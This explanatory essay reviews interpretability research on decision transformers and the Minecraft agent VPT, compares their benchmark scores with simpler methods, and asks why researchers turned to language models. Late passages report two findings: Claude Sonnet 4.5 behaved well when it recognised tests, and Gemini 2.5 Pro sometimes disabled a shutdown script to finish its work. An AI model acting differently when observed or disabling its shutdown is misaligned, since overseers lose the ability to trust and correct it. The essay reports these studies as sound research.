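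They also showed that MemoryDT hadn't quite learned the right rule. The correct turn depends on whether exactly one of two facts is true (exclusive or, XOR), so reversing the instruction should always reverse the turn. When the requested return was high, this didn't happen for one arrangement of the targets. This seems to be the look-back situation again, where changing the instruction took the model from strongly favoring a right turn to favoring neither turn clearly.

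The instruction feature is in the vectors that enter the network, before any attention layer. Bloom and Bailey did not examine the circuits that combine the instruction with the targets, so we know how MemoryDT encodes which object it saw, but not how it uses this information to choose which way to turn.

### VPT, the Minecraft agent

VPT is far larger, with 250 million parameters. OpenAI trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, and another model estimated the players' keyboard and mouse actions. Its transformer has four layers of 16 heads and a memory of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The version in *Interpretability in Action*, by Karolis Jucys and colleagues, was also trained by reinforcement learning for over 230,000 in-game hours, with rewards for progress towards a diamond pickaxe. It is therefore partly an online agent, so imitation can't explain all its behaviour.

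In the earlier of two studies, *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) tried to find circuits for tasks such as crafting, and ablated the attention heads one at a time. One head in the first layer, head 0.9, strongly affected the logit for attacking, the action that also chops trees. But ablating it barely affected the agent's performance. Other parts of the model may compensate for its loss, or the change in the logit may usually be too small to change the action. In either case, the result falls far short of identifying a circuit for mining diamonds.

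Jucys and colleagues also ran finer ablations on a recorded 15-second episode, replaying the same frames so that any change in the action probabilities had to come from the ablation. For each frame, they set each of the 8,192 numbers produced by the attention heads to zero, one at a time. In the frame they illustrate, head 0.9 again had the largest effect in the first layer. Across the episode, though, zeroing a single number made a noticeable difference only when the agent was uncertain, not when the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%.

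That may explain the earlier result, since VPT is often very certain. In front of a tree, its attack probability is often above 99.99%. The earlier result also shows that ablating small pieces can miss behaviour that many pieces support together. Jucys and colleagues did not ablate combinations of heads or the connections between them, and named this as a limitation.

They also wanted to know how an agent with a six-second memory could keep to a task lasting three to ten minutes. Its attention went mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few older key frames, such as the moment when a block broke or a message about a new tool appeared. They suggest that the key frames indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached, but call this speculative. When they removed the memory altogether, the agent barely managed to chop one log. This shows that the agent needs its memory, but not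 that the key frames are the important part of it.

### The villager-tree

Jucys and colleagues found the most striking failure in their study by watching the agent rather than looking inside it. They guessed that VPT might recognise trees by superficial features, so they placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and used invisible blocks to keep him still. The agent punched the villager to death in about 30% of episodes.

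They describe this as goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation. It could also be a recognition error, in which the agent still aims to chop wood but mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. One of their visualisations, of an image-processing layer, did not clearly separate the villager from the tree. That fits a recognition error better, though they offer the visualisation only as an illustration.

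Attempts to control when VPT attacks made it worse at its tasks. When researchers blocked any attack with a probability under 99%, VPT left the villager alone and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. They also tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. They subtracted the activations for a view of an empty field from those for a view of a tree, and added three times the difference to the first MLP. VPT then punched the air continually and could no longer complete its tasks. Subtracting the vector instead stopped it from punching a tree directly in front of it.

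Agents are difficult to study in this way. VPT samples its actions at random, so the same situation can turn out differently each time, and one run takes about 15 minutes of processor time. In an early trial, the agent threw away the logs it had been given, and it took more than 500 further episodes to see that again. Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat, because they analysed only one trained copy of VPT and another copy might behave differently.

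### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years examines a return-conditioned model. The closest work is *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google. Kobayashi and colleagues trained sequence models on recordings of expert agents, with no rewards, returns or descriptions of the goal. The agents had to visit coloured locations in a given order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The model was a transformer for the grid and a state-space model, a recurrent alternative, for the robot.

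On the grid, linear probes trained on the residual stream could identify which location the recorded agent was currently heading for. The probes became more confident in the correct answer as an episode went on and the agent's movements revealed more about its destination. They worked well from the middle layers to the last.

The researchers then tested whether they could control the models through the same activations. For each subgoal $g$ they trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$, which changes the residual stream vector $e$ at one layer:

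$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e.$$

The original network stayed fixed. Switching these matrices on in the right order made the models complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not appeared in training, with a high success rate. This worked best near the middle of the network. The probes could still read subgoals near the end, so a place where a probe can read a subgoal isn't necessarily a good place to change it.

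This is causal evidence that a small change to the activations can direct the model towards a subgoal. It is weaker evidence that the model normally steers itself in the same way, because the researchers trained each matrix to produce the behaviour. Such a matrix might work through a mechanism that the network doesn't use on its own.

Kobayashi and colleagues partly answered this with a further experiment. They trained a second network, without subgoal labels, to generate the matrices and decide when to switch between them. Its switches matched the real changes of subgoal almost perfectly. When they trained both networks together from scratch, this match disappeared, and the second network usually switched only once, at the start. Something the original network learned from predicting actions must therefore have made the subgoals easier to find. They caution that these were controlled tasks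 and that the method still needs testing on larger models.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examines IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict what happens next in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the state of the game nearly as well as more flexible probes, and changing the models' representations of that state changed their output in closely matching ways. But these models simulate the game rather than choose actions, so the results provide little evidence about how a decision transformer chooses its actions.

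*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a network that chooses actions in a game of sorting shapes into buckets. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the network's activations and measures how often a concept, such as the chosen bucket, is present when a given unit is active. A high score does not confirm that the unit represents the concept.

### Interventions and attention maps

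Interventions produced four findings about models that choose actions: the separate roles of the heads and MLP in the obstacle model, the instruction feature in MemoryDT, the influence of head 0.9 on VPT's attacks, and control of subgoals in the Google models. Only the finding about the instruction feature passed several different tests and held in a second return-conditioned model.

Most of the remaining evidence about decision transformers consists of attention maps. Chen and colleagues trained a version of the original model to predict returns in a task where the agent must pick up a key and reach a door. Its attention peaked around those two events, which they took as a sign that the model had learned to associate states with rewards. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test whether the prediction would change if the model could no longer attend to those events.

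*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* uses attention maps to argue that one part of the state directly influences the decision to fire. It also suggests that one head's attention moves from state to state along the path to the goal. Both claims are interpretations of attention maps and could be tested by ablating the heads concerned.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* bases its diagnosis on an attention map in which the first layer attends mostly to state tokens and little to return tokens. But low attention to the return doesn't by itself explain a missed target, as Bloom's obstacle model shows. Its head 1 attends less to the return token when an obstacle is ahead, and according to Bloom, this shift is part of how the model achieves a high return.

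## Did interest fall because simpler methods perform as well?

Few people may have studied the internals of decision transformers because much simpler methods score as well on the standard tasks. Researchers would then have lost interest in the model, and interpretability researchers, who mostly study models that other people care about, would have had no reason to take it up. Omori and colleagues have argued that simpler methods score as well. The link to interpretability is an inference, since none of the researchers quoted so far gave performance as a reason for not studying decision transformers.

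### How close the scores are

Chen and colleagues raised the question in the original paper, where they tested whether their model was just imitating the good part of the data. For comparison, they trained behaviour cloning on the 10%, 25% or 40% of recorded steps from the highest-return episodes. On eight datasets, covering three locomotion tasks and a reaching task, cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7 and the decision transformer 56.1. (The printed 56.1 seems slightly too high, since the decision transformer's eight scores average 54.9.) On the key-and-door task, with 10,000 random trajectories to learn from, filtered cloning succeeded 95.1% of the time and the decision transformer 94.6%.

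Chen and colleagues did not consider filtered cloning a realistic method, because finding the right percentage requires testing the resulting policies in the environment. This is less of a problem in practice. Later researchers used 10% for all the locomotion tasks, and the decision transformer also has a setting that someone must choose, the requested return.

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, December 2021) went further and removed the transformer. Its network has two layers of 1,024 units and no attention or memory. The input is the current state joined to either a target for the average future reward or a goal to reach. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, the reward version averaged 54.7, against 57.0 for the decision transformer and 56.2 for filtered cloning. Reaching that score took some care in choosing the network size and the amount of regularisation, which Emmons and colleagues think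 is why earlier attempts at the same idea had looked worse.

On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, the goal version scored 53.5 and the decision transformer 19.8. This comparison is unfair to the decision transformer because the goal version received the goal's location as input. With a reward target instead, the goal version's network scored 25.6. Filtered cloning is a fairer comparison because, like the decision transformer, it had no goal as input, and it scored 41.4. But Emmons and colleagues tuned their cloning baselines thoroughly and ran the decision transformer with its default settings.

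The usual rivals from conventional reinforcement learning are conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which both learn a value function. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, CQL adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where both averages run over the recorded data. The first term pushes down the value estimates for all actions and the second pushes the recorded ones back up, so actions that nobody tried end up with low estimates. IQL avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during value learning. It learns the value of a state with a lopsided squared error that punishes guessing too low more than guessing too high, which pulls the estimate towards the best of the recorded actions.

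The strongest case for the decision transformer comes from *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, by Prajjwal Bhargava and colleagues at Meta. They took the D4RL locomotion data and moved all of each trajectory's reward to its last step. CQL's average fell from 83.6 to 40.8, probably because it now had to pass value estimates back through the entire episode. The decision transformer's average fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. It also did much better than CQL on poor-quality robot data, although CQL held up better when poor data was combined with a lot of randomness. On human demonstrations, plain behaviour cloning beat both.

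In Bhargava and colleagues' main comparison, the behavior cloning baseline trained on all trajectories, good and bad, and scored 38.7 on the locomotion data. The comparison left out cloning on only the best trajectories, which they tested in a separate experiment on how much data each method needs.

In 2025, Omori and colleagues repeated the sparse-reward experiments with filtered cloning added. Filtered cloning averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the decision transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. It used about half the parameters and a third of the training time.

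That lead is small. The standard deviations are about six points for both methods, and most of the difference comes from a single dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where filtered cloning is ahead by 22 points. On the other eight datasets, the averages are 76.3 and 75.9. Bhargava and colleagues' run of the decision transformer on the same data also did slightly better, at 76.6. The results support the claim that filtered cloning performs as well with less compute, but they don't show that it performs better.

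Omori and colleagues also ran tests on two robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, where filtered cloning succeeded 89% of the time and the decision transformer 86%. For these tasks, they followed Bhargava and colleagues and gave the decision transformer a context of one time step. It had no history to attend to, so the result can't show whether history would have helped.

| Study | Tasks | Decision transformer | Filtered cloning | Plain cloning | CQL |
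|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Locomotion and reaching | 56.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Emmons and colleagues | Locomotion, including random data | 57.0 | 56.2 | 39.6 | 63.0 |
| Emmons and colleagues | AntMaze | 19.8 | 41.4 | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Locomotion, original rewards | 77.5 | – | 38.7 | 83.6 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Locomotion, sparse rewards | 76.6 | – | 38.7 | 40.8 |
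| Omori and colleagues | Locomotion, sparse rewards | 75.4 | 78.2 | 38.7 | 40.8 |

Scores are best compared within a row, since the studies used different sets of tasks, and even then small differences mean little. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that researchers often tune their methods by testing policies in the environment, and that the amount of tuning varies between studies. Differences in setup can change scores a lot. Emmons and colleagues got 11.4 for CQL on AntMaze when they ran it themselves, while the previously published average, on an older version of the data, was 50.6.

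### Newer comparisons and exceptions

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared a decision transformer with CQL and IQL on a simulated four-legged robot. In the sparse-reward version, they gave the best quarter of trajectories a reward of 1 and the rest 0. On medium-expert data with these rewards, the decision transformer scored 120.6, CQL 103.4 and IQL 86.0, but CQL matched or slightly beat the decision transformer on the other three sparse datasets. With the original rewards, the order on medium-expert data reversed, with IQL scoring 124.2 and the decision transformer 90.2. They did not test filtered cloning, the obvious comparison here because the reward of 1 marks exactly the trajectories that a filter would keep.

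Rawat compared the methods on a simulated pricing problem in which a retailer sells perishable stock while demand shifts. The two-layer network from *RvS* earned 97.0% of the best possible return, plain cloning 96.8%, a simplified decision transformer 96.3%, CQL 92.6% and a variant of IQL 91.8%. Plain cloning could only score this well if the recorded behaviour was already good, so the problem leaves little room to tell the better methods apart.

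Atari is the clear exception. Chen and colleagues used only 500,000 recorded steps per game, and cloning the best 10% of those scored 28.5 on Breakout, against 267.5 for the decision transformer. On Pong the scores were 2.5 and 106.1. Cloning all the data scored much higher than cloning the best 10%, at 138.9 on Breakout and 85.2 on Pong, so filtering seems to have removed useful data. The decision transformer could learn from lower-scoring play without having to imitate it.

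Omori and colleagues also mention an improved version of the decision transformer, the Q-value Regularized Decision Transformer. It adds ideas from value-based learning and, by their account, consistently beats both the original and conventional methods on D4RL, so their criticism applies to the original model and not to every transformer for offline reinforcement learning. But adding value learning removes some of the original's appeal for interpretability, because researchers have one more influence on the model's actions to explain.

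### Why the scores match

A state is Markov when it contains everything from the past that matters for what happens next:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

In Hopper, for instance, the state lists the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and the simulator computes the next state from those and the chosen action. When states are Markov like this, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so a network without memory is at no disadvantage.

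To explain their result, Omori and colleagues argue that without the return as input, a decision transformer on Markov states should learn roughly what behaviour cloning learns. They add that if episodes either succeed or fail, the return only indicates which ones succeeded, and filtered cloning uses the same information by removing the failures.

Suppose a log contains 300 episodes that all pass through the same state, and 100 of them succeeded. In the successful episodes the agent turned left 80 times and right 20 times. In the failures it turned left 50 times and right 150 times. Plain cloning learns to turn left with probability $130/300$, or 43%. Filtered cloning sees only the successes and learns 80%. A decision transformer that receives a requested return of 1 should learn the same thing,

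$$p(\text{left} \mid s, \hat{R}=1) = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%,$$

and with a requested return of 0 it should turn left 25% of the time. Filtered cloning can't do that, but benchmarks only reward the high-return behaviour.

The failures still affect the decision transformer's weights and may help it a little. When Omori and colleagues trained it on only the best trajectories, its locomotion average fell from 75.4 to 72.9, though this difference is also well within the spread.

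Graded rewards could in principle let the requested return control behavior more finely. Emmons and colleagues tested this with their two-layer network on Walker2d medium-expert data. Requesting a score of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. The network could reproduce the medium policy or the expert policy but nothing in between, so even with graded rewards, the requested return mostly selected which of the two to imitate.

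Bhargava and colleagues separated the effect of the return from that of the transformer. They removed the return from a decision transformer with a one-step context, leaving a transformer that does behaviour cloning. On machine-generated recordings of a robot arm moving a can, with sparse rewards, success fell from 93% to 49%. On expert human demonstrations, where every recording has the same return, removing it made almost no difference. On a harder task with the same kind of data, the transformer succeeded 52% of the time without the return and 53% with it, while an ordinary feed-forward network reached 79%.

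The Markov explanation is incomplete, however. It concerns what the best action depends on, but these networks learn to predict recorded actions. If several policies produced the log, the past can help with that even when the state is Markov, because it shows which policy was acting:

$$p(a_t \mid h_t, s_t) = \sum_k p(k \mid h_t, s_t)\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before the current state and $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th policy in the log. A driver who has been drifting out of lane for the last minute will probably drift again, even if the car is in the middle of the lane now.

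Atari scores dropped when Chen and colleagues cut the context to one step. They suggested that a longer context helps the model identify which policy produced the actions. Earlier steps might also supply information missing from the current frames. Bhargava and colleagues likewise found that a longer context helped on Atari, up to 64 steps, but not on D4RL. Some of the D4RL data also mixes many policies, and neither paper explains why history helps on Atari but not on D4RL.

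### Attention with nothing to do

Whether earlier parts of the sequence are useful matters for interpretability, even to researchers who don't care about scores. If they aren't useful, someone who studies the internals of a decision transformer trained on Hopper may find a lot of attention that has very little effect on the model's output, and would learn nothing about how such models remember or plan.

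The network would still need some of the attention to bring in the requested return, as in Bloom's one-step obstacle model. The network in *RvS* doesn't need attention for this because it takes the return and the state as a single input.

These models may also use history they don't need. Bhargava and colleagues compared networks trained with different context lengths, which showed that a network can manage on D4RL without past steps. But a network trained with 20 steps of context might still rely on the earlier ones, for example by working out a speed from two positions when the current state already includes it. One simple test would be to ablate a trained Hopper model's attention to earlier steps and see whether its actions change. None of the studies in the previous section ran this test on a D4RL task.

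Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a task where the past matters, as Bloom did with MemoryDT. Atari would also work, though it would require image inputs and a larger network. The match in scores is a good reason not to use D4RL locomotion models to study memory, but a much weaker reason to avoid decision transformers altogether.

### Whether interest faded

The evidence that researchers lost interest in the decision transformer is weak. The citation count from Omori and colleagues is a running total, so it can't fall. Steady growth could produce the same total as a peak in 2022 followed by a collapse. Showing a decline would require yearly counts, preferably of papers that trained the model, since a paper may cite it only to report that another method works better.

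Recent papers show that people still use the model, although they don't rule out a decline in interest. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) adapts a ready-made version from the software company Hugging Face to a problem in mobile networks. Jackson and colleagues included the model among the twelve methods they reimplemented, and Rawat's survey for economists devotes a section to it. Caunhye and Jeewa's comparison dates from November 2025.

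The decision transformer may have lost its place as a leading method while researchers remained interested in it. Jackson and colleagues recommend IQL and ReBRAC as the clearest baselines for new work, and *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) builds on IQL. But the decision transformer never clearly led the field on D4RL, so it isn't clear how much standing it had to lose.

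### Whether interpretability follows performance

The dates don't fit this explanation well. Chen and colleagues reported the match with filtered cloning in the original paper, and *RvS* followed in December 2021, fourteen months before Bloom's first post on decision transformers. All the dedicated interpretability work therefore came after researchers could have known that simpler methods did as well. Omori and colleagues made the most direct case against the model in 2025, after that work had stopped. In 2023, when the dedicated studies appeared, Bhargava and colleagues recommended the decision transformer for sparse rewards and poor data.

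The results on simpler methods may still have reduced interest somewhat. Three studies by overlapping authors show that these results didn't deter everyone, but other people may have read *RvS* and chosen to study something else. There is no record of anyone doing so. Researchers who put their doubts in writing gave other reasons. For example, Steiner worried that Bloom's model was too much of a toy, and Nanda warned that reinforcement learning adds complications.

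If interpretability researchers favored the methods that perform best, we would expect them to have studied CQL and IQL, which beat the decision transformer on many tasks with frequent rewards. Each of these methods also contains a network that estimates how good an action is, which gives researchers something specific to explain. They could study which features of a state raise that estimate, or how CQL's penalty changes what the network represents.

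A search in late 2026 found no interpretability studies of the most successful offline methods. This is only tentative evidence, because one search can easily miss studies, especially those described as "explainable" or "visual" analysis. But if it is right, these methods have received even less interpretability attention than the decision transformer, so poor performance can't explain the lack of attention.

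The search did find older work on deep Q-networks, the online agents that became famous for learning Atari games from the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016) analysed what these networks represent and reported that they group similar states in a hierarchy without being explicitly programmed to. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) proposed a version of the network that is easier to study and scored comparably on Atari. So using a value function doesn't prevent interpretability work, and a famous result may well attract it. But fame is different from a slightly higher D4RL score, and the decision transformer was fairly famous too.

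The comparison with the decision transformer is weaker because CQL and IQL normally use plain feed-forward networks, so interpretability tools developed for attention heads don't apply to them. A general lack of interest in offline reinforcement learning would be the simpler explanation, since it would cover all three methods. But it is possible that performance put researchers off the decision transformer while architecture put them off CQL and IQL.

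### Why a testbed need not be a top performer

Even if every step of the argument were true, it would not justify ignoring the decision transformer. People study a testbed because it makes a question easier to answer. Othello-GPT is useful for studying how a transformer tracks a board, and would be even if a conventional program played far better Othello. Likewise, finding the instruction feature in MemoryDT did not require MemoryDT to be the best way to solve its task, which an online agent had already solved.

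Performance matters partly because a model has to be good enough at its task to have competent behaviour to explain. Findings about a deployed model are also directly useful, while findings about a testbed have to carry over to another system first. It is harder to argue that findings about decision transformers will carry over if nobody expects future systems to resemble them. But filtered cloning and two-layer networks don't resemble the most capable AI systems any more closely, so the fact that decision transformers lose to them on Hopper has little bearing on whether the findings would carry over.

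The results on simpler methods could even suggest useful experiments. If a two-layer network responds to a requested return about as well as a transformer, researchers could train both on the same recordings and check whether they represent the return the same way. Agreement would suggest that the representation comes from the data and the training objective, and a difference would show what the transformer contributes. If the two networks scored equally, researchers could not dismiss either representation as coming from a network that failed to learn the task.

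## How language models drew the attention

Performance explains little of the neglect, but researchers may also have passed over decision transformers because language models seemed a better use of their time. This is an opportunity-cost argument. A decision transformer can be worth studying and still be the wrong choice, if the same month spent on a language model would teach people more. The argument has four premises:

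1. Interpretability matters most for capable, widely deployed systems.
2. Those systems are language models.
3. Findings from small action models transfer poorly to them.
4. Researchers don't have time to study everything.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about decision transformers. But interpretability teams have stated most of its premises when explaining their own priorities, so only applying them to decision transformers is an inference.

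### What interpretability teams prioritise

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has been the most explicit about how it chooses what to study. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems by how much they matter for a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It advises researchers who want to explore freely to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles important aspects of future systems and looks promising for several reasons. It excludes toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small because researchers could too easily end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise".

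Google DeepMind doesn't rule such projects out, but it expects them to have a more convincing goal and a better test of progress. Work on MemoryDT would have to meet that higher standard, because the model is far smaller than GPT-2 Small and processes no language. In a companion post about research areas, Google DeepMind says it is "most excited about work studying normal LLMs" (large language models) when the aim is to explain what drives a model's behaviour.

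In December 2022, Nanda suggested analysing a decision transformer. Three years later, he presented the new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He is the best-known person to have recommended studying these models, but the team he now leads uses criteria that count against them.

Anthropic's job advertisements show its priorities. In one, it seeks researchers to develop "methods for understanding LLMs", with experiments run "quickly in toy scenarios and at scale in large models". In another, it tells prospective managers that the team wants to understand "how modern large language models work internally". Anthropic also lists *Toy Models of Superposition* among the team's notable publications. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and a toy model can show it without any language. So Anthropic does use small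 models, but mainly to learn about large ones. The advertisements show what Anthropic is hiring for, but they aren't an argument that other models are unimportant.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from a Stanford researcher's blog, similarly recommends analysing "problems that really matter", not only toy problems built to show off a method.

Sharkey and colleagues, who include Bloom and Nanda, are less partial to language models. They observe in their review that most of the field's work covers a few families of model, and they treat it as an open question how far the findings hold elsewhere. That is a reason to study more kinds of network. But they also warn that results from toy models may not generalise and that researchers tend to pick tasks because they are easy to interpret, and both warnings apply to a one-layer model in a grid world.

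The statements from Nanda's team came too late to have caused the neglect, since dedicated work on decision transformers stopped in October 2023. They may describe what researchers already thought by then, but what researchers worked on is better evidence. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had applied them to a language model. This timing is consistent with language models having drawn researchers' effort away, but it doesn't show that anyone considered decision transformers and rejected them.

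### The case for studying deployed systems

The best argument for working on deployed systems is that the results can be used immediately. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Without that intervention, the results would have been falsely reassuring about a model that many people were about to use. No finding about a decision transformer could have been useful in the same way, because nobody was relying on such a model.

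A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. The team accepts that the biggest insights may come from undirected exploration and thinks some fraction of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much. But it expects curiosity-driven work to be over-represented already, because researchers enjoy it.

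The objection does little for decision transformers in particular, because curiosity could lead a researcher to any network at all.

 

A stronger reply is that if the field put too much effort into one method for language models, moving a few people to decision transformers in 2024 would have sacrificed less than the argument assumes. The main alternative that year was work on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind later cut back its own work on them because it concluded that they weren't useful enough to justify the field's effort, though it still values them for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

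### Language models that act

In early 2023, decision transformers appealed to people interested in agents because they chose actions, while most language models only produced text. That contrast had weakened by late 2025, when Google DeepMind was searching transcripts from the reinforcement-learning training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour. It also listed "agentic tool calls", in which a model operates other software, among the things that make current models hard to reverse-engineer.

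Researchers can therefore study goals directly in a language model. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

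This weakens the case for a separate model of agency. However, the experiment explained the behaviour through text and prompts, without examining whether any internal state encodes the goal of finishing the task. That is difficult to determine in a large language model. Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 computations in sequence while producing one token, but around 100,000 over a chain of thought of a thousand tokens. Most interpretability methods were developed to study the computation behind a single token.

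MemoryDT performs six computations for each action, counting two per layer. It takes its earlier actions as input, but its context holds fewer than 30 tokens. These limits make a full explanation much more realistic, but they also mean that the model lacks the long reasoning that researchers most need to understand in current language models.

### Whether findings transfer

Suppose a finding about a decision transformer has a probability $p$ of also holding in language models, would be worth $V$ if it did, and takes $c$ hours to reach. Its expected value per hour is

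$$\frac{pV}{c}.$$

If $p$ is 0.1, the project must take a tenth of the time to be as worthwhile as making an equally valuable finding directly in a language model. That is possible, because small models are quick to train and test. But nobody has measured $p$, and much of the disagreement about toy models comes from different guesses about its value.

Bloom's obstacle model somewhat supports a low guess. It avoided walls largely because Minigrid happens to number their colour 5, the kind of quirk that Nanda's team worries about. The instruction feature in MemoryDT supports a higher guess, since language models also often represent a concept as a direction in their activations.

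The strongest case that findings from language models transfer to decision transformers is that some circuits recur across transformers. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Researchers have found such heads in small and large language models. In a decision transformer, an induction head would find an earlier state like the current one and copy the action taken there. This would be easy to test on a task where states repeat, but the published studies of decision transformers don't demonstrate such a circuit. Finding one would show that a general copying mechanism transfers, but a mechanism for pursuing a goal still might not.

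Sharkey and colleagues consider it unresolved whether different networks learn the same features and circuits, an idea called universality. Sparse autoencoders don't easily settle the question, because each one learns the features of a single network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot models, notes that this makes similar concepts hard to compare across models. Some researchers now train one shared dictionary of features on several networks. Training one on a decision transformer and a language model would test universality directly, although the two models would need some common subject matter.

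Poor transfer also affects interpretability work outside action models. In an appendix, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that much of the field's work "doesn't transfer well" to different kinds of AI. It suggests favouring topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition. Researchers could study such topics in a decision transformer, but they could also use an even simpler toy model.

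Interpretability methods transfer from language models to other transformers more easily than findings do. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) applied two methods popular in language-model research, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to a transformer that predicts legal moves on a 6-by-6 Othello board. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider, sparser network. The original model's accuracy was 99.62%, compared with 99.3% to 99.6% with the replacements in place. Zhang trained the replacements to preserve the model's predictions, so their high accuracy is partly a result of that training and doesn't prove that they found the features the original network uses.

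In this case the methods moved from language models to a small action model. Bloom expected the same for decision transformers, and in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* he asked for help to "translate ideas from LLMs". Under the opportunity-cost argument, the useful transfer is in the other direction, from action models to language models. Nanda's team counts testing a method on an unrealistic model as a contribution, and thinks this is often the main value of such work. But a researcher who wants to improve methods for language models can usually test them on a small language model, which avoids the doubt about whether results from an action model carry over to language models.

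### How scarce researchers' time is

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda. A field of that size could spare two or three people for decision transformers, so an overall shortage of researchers can't explain why the searches found no studies from 2025 or 2026.

Each researcher still has time to study only a few things. If hundreds of researchers rank their options in roughly the same way, and decision transformers come tenth on everyone's list, nobody will study them, even if the field would benefit from one person doing so. Researchers often learn more from the first few studies of a neglected model than from another study of a popular one, and Google DeepMind says that less explored settings are more interesting because they have more easy discoveries left.

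But decision transformers aren't the only neglected subject. Google DeepMind calls the interpretability of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems at length, "extremely neglected" and thinks the field is "dropping the ball". A researcher looking for a neglected topic can choose reasoning models and study deployed systems at the same time. This is probably the best reply to the argument that decision transformers deserve study simply because they are neglected.

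### Bloom's change of subject

Bloom contributed to all three dedicated studies of decision transformers. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, he wrote that the models might let researchers explore many alignment-relevant phenomena "in game-like contexts". According to his LessWrong profile, he then co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research, and later joined an interpretability team concerned with deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims.

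Bloom's sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small became a common reference point. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2024), a student talk on reinforcement learning, used features from those autoencoders to introduce interpretability. One student's slides are weak evidence, but they show how easily a newcomer interested in reinforcement learning could come across Bloom's work on language models first.

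The profile gives no reason for the change, and a brief search in late 2026 found no explanation from Bloom elsewhere. His frustration with MemoryDT's return token had drawn him towards other trajectory models, not language models, so it doesn't explain the change. He may have moved because he thought language models mattered more, more people wanted the tools, or funding and colleagues were easier to find. His move is consistent with the opportunity-cost argument but doesn't confirm it. It also shows that one person's change of interest could end most of the work on the subject.

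### Robot models as a test

Vision-language-action models help separate two possible causes of the neglect. They learn from recorded behaviour, as decision transformers do, but they usually start from a model that already handles language. If researchers avoided decision transformers because they saw little value in studying imitation, they should have avoided these robot models too.

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) describes how developers usually build vision-language-action models (VLAs). They take a model pretrained on images and text, train it on a large collection of recordings from different robots, and then fine-tune it on a smaller number of demonstrations of particular tasks. Some of these models, such as OpenVLA and RT-2, predict actions as discrete tokens, just as a language model predicts words. Others add a separate component for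 continuous movements. In π0, this component is called the action expert and uses flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. The user requests a behaviour with a written instruction, whereas a decision transformer is given a target return.

That paper studies the internal representations of π0's transformer and justifies this choice by calling the vision-language model "the core component" of the robot model's ability. This is unusually direct evidence that the pretrained part attracted the researchers' attention.

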